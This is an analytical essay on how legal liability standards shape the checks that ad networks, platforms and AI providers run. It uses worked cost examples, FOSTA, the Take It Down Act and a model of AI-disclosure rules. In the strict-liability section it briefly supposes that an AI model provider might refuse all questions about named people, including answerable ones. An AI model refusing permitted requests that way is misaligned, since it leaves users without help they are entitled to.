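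Ad networks ask publishers for payment details, confirm that they control the site and scan it for banned material. Many also read a file called ads.txt, in which a site lists the companies allowed to sell its ad space. This stops a fraudster from selling space falsely described as The New York Times's, but it doesn't identify AI-generated sites, which can fill in their own files truthfully.

A better check is to compare the number of articles a site publishes with the number of writers it names, as MSN could have done with BNN. If a site names ten writers and publishes 1,000 articles a day, each writer would have to finish one about every five minutes of an eight-hour day. The ad network could then run a sample of 20 articles through a text detector for less than $8.

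An ad network shouldn't refuse to pay a site only because its text is AI-written, since an editor may have checked it carefully. The network should use the results to decide which sites to question, then ask who reviews the articles and how the site handles corrections. If nobody reviews them, the network can stop paying, which removes much of the owner's reason to publish unchecked stories. The network doesn't have to judge whether any particular story is true, which most ad networks are far from able to do.

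## How each standard changes what intermediaries do

A profit-seeking intermediary compares the cost of a check with the damages, fines and lost customers the check would prevent, and has little reason to count harm or benefit to anyone else. Each legal standard therefore supports a fairly definite prediction of how companies will behave, although some of these predictions have little evidence behind them.

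### Strict liability and lawful material

Under strict liability, an intermediary pays for every harmful item it misses, so it will drop any material that earns less than the damages it expects to pay. Suppose a post earns a platform one cent, is worth 50 cents to its writer and readers, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1,000 of harm. The expected harm is 10 cents, so the public is better off with the post, but the platform would lose nine cents by carrying it and so removes it. An AI model provider in the same position might refuse all questions about named people, including those it could answer correctly.

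The prediction is different for a platform that charges for access. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that sells firms access to its users, as an ad network does. Some firms are harmful, and the platform can deter them by raising its price or pay for audits that detect and block them. If harmful firms can pay for all the harm they do, the platform doesn't need to be liable. If they can't, liability gives the platform a reason to audit, but full liability can make it audit too much.

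Suppose an honest advertiser gains $20 from reaching a user and has a 10% chance of causing the user a $100 loss. A harmful advertiser gains $30 and has a 50% chance of causing the same loss. Neither can pay damages. The platform charges both $20, the most the honest advertiser will pay. Blocking the harmful advertiser saves the user $50 on average and costs the advertiser its $30 gain, so society is $20 better off. The platform loses its $20 fee but avoids liability. If it would owe $80 for a $100 loss, it avoids paying $40 on average and gains $20 from blocking, the same as society. If it would owe the full $100, it avoids paying $50 on average and gains $30, more than society does, so it spends too much on audits.

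This result counts the $10 that the harmful advertiser keeps after paying the fee as a benefit to society. That makes sense for a risky product that is real, but not for a fraud. If the $10 is excluded, the platform should owe the full $100, so the case for full liability is stronger for fraudulent advertisements than for harmful firms in general.

Hua and Spier also found that when audits block some safe firms by mistake, the best level of liability stays the same or rises, because the platform loses revenue from every safe firm it blocks and so audits too little. Liability had the opposite effect in the example of the one-cent post. The results differ because an ad network collects much of an honest advertiser's gain through its price, while the platform in the post example collected only one cent of the post's 50 cents of value. Strict liability therefore threatens honest advertising much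 less than it threatens ordinary conversation.

It can also be hard to trace harm to a platform. *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (2021) argues that strict liability works for material that is itself the harm, such as child sexual abuse images, but may be impractical for disinformation, where individuals later commit the harmful act.

Companies have withdrawn lawful services when their legal risk increased. In March 2018 the US Congress passed FOSTA, which removed some of Section 230's protection for material that promotes prostitution or sex trafficking. The law did not impose strict liability, but within days Craigslist, a classified advertising site, closed its whole American personals section, including advertisements from people who only wanted a date.

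No clear case has emerged of a company withdrawing an AI service because a court held it liable for a false answer. Google told the Munich court in 2026 that liability would make AI in search impossible, but nearly four months after losing there, it was in court in Aachen over answers from its AI Mode. The Munich order covered only particular claims, so Google's response is weak evidence of what it would do under general strict liability. Companies have, however, narrowed AI services after complaints. In January 2025, for example, Apple suspended its AI summaries of news notifications after the BBC complained that one had falsely reported a murder suspect's suicide attempt.

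### The reward for not looking

If liability depends on knowledge, a company can protect itself by not finding out. Two New York cases in the 1990s made this problem famous. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the online service CompuServe carried a newsletter supplied by a contractor without reviewing it before publication. A competitor of the newsletter sued over allegedly defamatory statements in it. The court ruled for CompuServe because the company neither knew nor had reason to know about the statements.

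In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), an anonymous user of Prodigy's bulletin board accused a brokerage firm of fraud. Unlike CompuServe, Prodigy enforced content rules with software and volunteers. The court held that this editorial control made Prodigy a publisher, which could be liable even for a message it did not know about. The firm's president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so a host that deleted such accusations to avoid liability might have deleted a useful warning.

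Suppose a service carries 100 defamatory posts a year, each causing $5,000 of harm. Screening costs $50,000, catches 80 of the posts, and brings in another $100,000 of revenue by making the service more pleasant. Under the rule in *Stratton Oakmont*, a service that screens must also pay $100,000 for the 20 posts it misses, so it loses $50,000 overall by screening. It does better to stop screening, which leaves the victims with $500,000 of uncompensated harm.

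Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 partly to remove this penalty for screening. With immunity, the service in the example would gain $50,000 by screening, and the uncompensated harm would fall to $100,000. But immunity preserves only profitable screening, so if users enjoy the defamatory gossip, the service has no financial reason to remove it.

European hosts can face a similar incentive. Hua and Spier cite a policy paper by Lefouili and Madio, which warns that the EU's protection for hosts creates "perverse incentives for platforms not to monitor online activity". The Digital Services Act reduces the problem because under it a host doesn't lose its protection merely for investigating voluntarily and in good faith. But what the host finds can still give it knowledge and a duty to act. A standard of reasonable care deals with the problem more directly, because failing to look can itself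 be careless.

### Quick removal after a complaint

A host that is liable only after notice can avoid liability by removing whatever people complain about. Several studies suggest that many hosts do. In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom posted an out-of-copyright text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli with ten internet providers, then complained to each in the name of an invented copyright owner. Seven removed the text. In 2011 the Centre for Internet and Society in India sent flawed notices to seven intermediaries, and six removed more than they had to. Both experiments are small and old, and they can't show how often real people send false complaints.

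Jennifer Urban and colleagues studied real copyright notices on a much larger scale. They examined a random sample of about 1,800 requests from more than 108 million, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4% of the requests targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, and about 28% raised questions about their validity. The study assessed the notices, not Google's responses, so these figures don't measure how often material was wrongly removed. Comparable figures for complaints about AI-generated material are missing.

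*Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms* (De Chiara, Manna and colleagues, 2024) models what happens when both the platform's filter and the copyright owner's detection system make mistakes. A stricter filter blocks more infringing uploads but also more lawful ones. For example, if 50 of 1,000 uploads infringe copyright, a filter that catches 80% of those and wrongly blocks 8% of the rest will stop 40 infringing uploads and 76 lawful ones.

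They concluded that making platforms liable without punishing inaccurate notices may backfire. They would make a copyright owner pay a penalty if a platform successfully challenges its notice, with a larger penalty when the owner stood to recover more in damages. They would also stop protecting established platforms that remove material promptly after a notice but make no effort to filter it beforehand.

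The penalty for inaccurate notices would suit a film studio whose software sends thousands of them, but it might deter a woman from asking a platform to remove a fake intimate image. It would be safer to punish individuals only for deliberate lies.

### The Take It Down Act's first weeks

The Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images shared without consent, and it puts strong pressure on them to comply. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* gives the maximum civil penalty as $53,088 per offence. Suppose a picture earns a platform ten cents, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) imposes the maximum penalty for one in every 100 valid requests that platforms refuse. Refusing a valid request would then cost about $531 on average. The platform would save money by removing every picture that people complained about, as long as at least one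 request in about 5,300 was valid. It also wouldn't spend more than ten cents investigating a request, because that is the most it could gain by keeping the picture.

The FTC began enforcement quickly. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the agency wrote to at least 15 leading companies on 11 May, opened a complaints website on 19 May and sent a dozen warning letters the next day. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that the letters went to websites with tools that turn pictures of clothed people into sexualised ones. These sites are probably not the hosts most likely to remove lawful pictures out of caution.

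The law firm Orrick notes that the Act's duty to make "reasonable efforts" to find copies is unclear. Because the removal deadline is so short, the firm recommends that companies look for material before anyone complains. This could protect victims earlier but could also increase mistaken removals.

None of this shows how many lawful images platforms have removed. The FTC (2026) takes complaints about platforms that ignore valid removal requests or provide no way to make them, so its records will mostly cover material that platforms wrongly left up. To measure wrongful removals, independent reviewers would need to examine a random sample of the requests that platforms granted.

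### Matching competitors

If custom sets the standard, a company is safest doing what its competitors do. It has little legal reason to introduce a better check, since the usual one already protects it. If the better check became common, the company would have to keep using it.

The best evidence comes from medicine. In 2013 the legal scholar Michael Frakes studied American states that had switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national custom. The gap between a state's use of various treatments and the national rate shrank by 30 to 50%. Doctors apparently moved towards the custom that courts would apply to them.

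AI model providers have not converged in the same way. Their hallucination rates still differed widely in Artificial Analysis's autumn 2026 tests. But few courts have judged providers by industry custom, so these differences don't refute the prediction. Convergence would help the public only if the custom were good. Most of the voice-cloning products Consumer Reports tested had no technical check of consent, and a new company that copied them could have said it was following normal practice.

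A standard based on cost and risk gives companies a better reason to improve their checks, because a claimant can fault a company for skipping a cheap, effective check even if nobody in the trade uses it. But companies cannot easily predict what this standard requires, so a cautious one may check more than it has to.

### When disclosure pays a platform

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models whether a platform should require creators to disclose their use of AI. It covers the platform's profit, not its legal liability.

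A creator can make content by hand, use AI and disclose it, or use AI and hide it. Handmade content has a quality of 1 and costs c to make. AI content has quality v and costs δc, where δ is a fraction, so a low δ means a large saving. The platform keeps a share r of the revenue. Viewers value labelled AI content at only a fraction f of its quality, and f varies between creators because some audiences mind AI more than others. The platform's detector catches hidden AI use with probability β. A creator who is caught pays a penalty p, and the loss of trust multiplies the value of the content by a further fraction, k. The creator's expected profits are

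By hand: (1 − r) − c

AI, disclosed: (1 − r)·f·v − δc

AI, hidden: (1 − r)·[β·(f·k·v − p) + (1 − β)·v] − δc

Suppose a handmade video brings in $100 and costs $50 to make, while AI can make an equally good one for $25. The platform takes 30% of revenue, and its detector catches 60% of hidden AI use. This creator's audience values labelled AI videos at 60% of their quality, and getting caught reduces that value by another fifth. She would earn $20 by hand, $17 by disclosing AI use and about $23 by hiding it, so without a penalty she hides it. An $11 penalty reduces her expected profit from hiding to less than $19, so she goes back to making the video by hand. The platform's commission then rises from about $21 to $30. The platform benefits even though production costs double, because the creator pays those costs.

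The table applies the model's equations to all creators, assuming that AI halves their costs. Amounts are averages per creator. Without the disclosure rule, the platform still labels the AI content that its detector catches.

| AI quality (handmade = 100%) | Platform's best penalty | Platform's revenue without rule | Platform's revenue with rule | Creators' profit without rule | Creators' profit with rule |
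|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None needed | $30.0 | $30.0 | $20.0 | $20.0 |
| 100% | $11 | $26.8 | $28.1 | $27.4 | $24.5 |
| 150% | $31 | $32.0 | $31.5 | $48.6 | $37.7 |
| 250% | $0 | $52.5 | $49.0 | $97.5 | $89.4 |

At 60% quality nobody uses AI, so the rule changes nothing. At 100%, creators use AI mainly because it is cheap, and labels put off many of their viewers. Under the rule, some of these creators go back to working by hand, which earns the platform more. At 150% and above, AI content is so attractive that the platform loses more from labelling and discouraging it than it gains from honesty.

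The cost saving also has to be moderate. If AI content is 20% better than handmade content, the rule raises the platform's revenue when AI halves costs, but lowers it when AI saves 10% or 95%. When the saving is small, the creators who use AI are mostly those whose audiences don't mind it, so the platform loses good content by discouraging them. When the saving is very large, most creators would keep using AI, so the rule mainly adds labels that put viewers off.

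As AI improves, the platform first prevents all hiding, then tolerates some of it, and finally imposes no penalty. The penalty rises at first, from $11 to $31 in the table, because hiding becomes more tempting. Beyond a certain point, a penalty high enough to stop all hiding would drive away too much profitable content. Once AI content is valuable enough, a more accurate detector reduces the platform's profit under the rule, because it exposes more popular videos to viewers' distrust.

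Creators lose overall because the rule makes AI less profitable for them and gives them nothing in return. Creators who would have hidden their AI use must accept the label, risk the penalty or pay the full cost of working by hand. In the model, those who already worked by hand earn the same as before. In practice they might gain viewers from labelled competitors, so the model may overstate creators' losses.

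The model also assumes that creators can correct a false accusation of AI use through a free appeal, and that hidden AI content harms nobody. Neither assumption is safe for deepfakes. If the model is right about profit, platforms will want to enforce disclosure least when AI content is most attractive. Deepfakes are probably also most convincing then, so a legal duty is most useful at that stage.

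### Do labels discourage honesty?

The model depends on viewers valuing labelled content less, and there is some evidence that they do. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, one by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer and the other by Carney, Riveros and Tully, which report that engagement can decline when content has an AI label. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that this could discourage disclosure. In an older experiment by Luo and colleagues, chatbots or people made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, and telling customers at the start that the caller was a chatbot reduced purchases by about 80%. Sales calls are very different from social media posts, though, and a study of voice cloning by Schanke and colleagues found that disclosure doesn't always reduce trust.

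Many creators leave their AI content unlabelled. In August 2025 the research group AI Forensics examined TikTok accounts that used AI agents to produce posts. The accounts' owners had applied TikTok's label to about 30% of the posts, and TikTok had labelled another 1%. Creators may omit the label because they fear losing viewers, don't know the rule or want to deceive. An experiment that randomly varied how widely a platform showed honestly labelled posts could separate these explanations, but such evidence is missing.

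Platforms can reduce the disadvantage of disclosing AI use by promising not to show a post to fewer people just because its creator disclosed it. They could then reduce visibility only for posts whose creators hid their AI use or that broke another rule. Viewers might still prefer handmade work, but the platform wouldn't add its own penalty.

### Keeping checks from becoming paperwork

Lawmakers could protect companies that document reasonable checks. Companies would then have less reason to avoid looking for problems, since recording a detector's failures would not automatically lose them a lawsuit. But they might produce the documents without making the checks. An editor who approves 200 AI-written articles in an eight-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each, even if every approval form is complete. Abiri cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who warned in 2019 that companies can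 take over accountability rules based on process and called for audits of substance instead.

One way to test whether an editor's review catches errors is to add articles with known errors to her queue. If she approves 15 of 20 articles with invented quotations, the publisher shouldn't receive the protection, however good its records are. The test articles would need to resemble ordinary work, and someone would have to remove them before publication.

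Audits can fail in a similar way if the company chooses and pays the auditor, or knows which items the auditor will examine. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for independent annual audits. A company can't prepare for a random sample, and even a fairly small one is useful. If 20 of 2,000 randomly chosen advertisements were fraudulent, the true rate would probably be between about 0.6% and 1.5%. The regulator should choose the auditor and publish the results, including how much lawful material the platform blocked.

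Fines that depend on revenue can influence large and small companies more evenly. A fixed fine of $53,088 equals about ten seconds of Meta's 2024 revenue, but more than half the annual income of a forum that earns $100,000. It could frighten the forum into deleting lawful posts, while a single violation would barely affect Meta. The EU already allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover under the Digital Services Act. However, regulators may mostly punish missing reports, because these are easier to prove than poor checking, and companies may respond by hiring people to write reports. Regulators can prevent this by tying most of the fine to measured failures and counting wrongful removals as failures too.

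Insurers have their own reason to care about checking, because they pay claims when it fails. A media liability insurer could require a newspaper to compare AI-supplied quotations with their sources, and charge more if the newspaper refused. The requirement would soon lose its effect if the insurer only asked whether the newspaper had an AI policy, since any newspaper could write one quickly. The newspaper would have a much better reason to check if the insurer sampled its published articles, based premiums on past errors and left the newspaper to pay the first part of each claim.

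Some insurers may prefer not to cover AI at all. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A publisher with such an exclusion would bear the whole cost of an AI error, which should encourage it to check AI material if it has money to lose. A publisher with few assets might go bankrupt and leave the victim unpaid. An exclusion also gives a publisher a reason to hide its AI use from its insurer, much as creators hide theirs from platforms. Insurers could reduce both problems by covering AI-assisted work only if the publisher keeps the sources for each article and lets the insurer inspect them. There is still no evidence that exclusions or conditions have changed how publishers check AI material.
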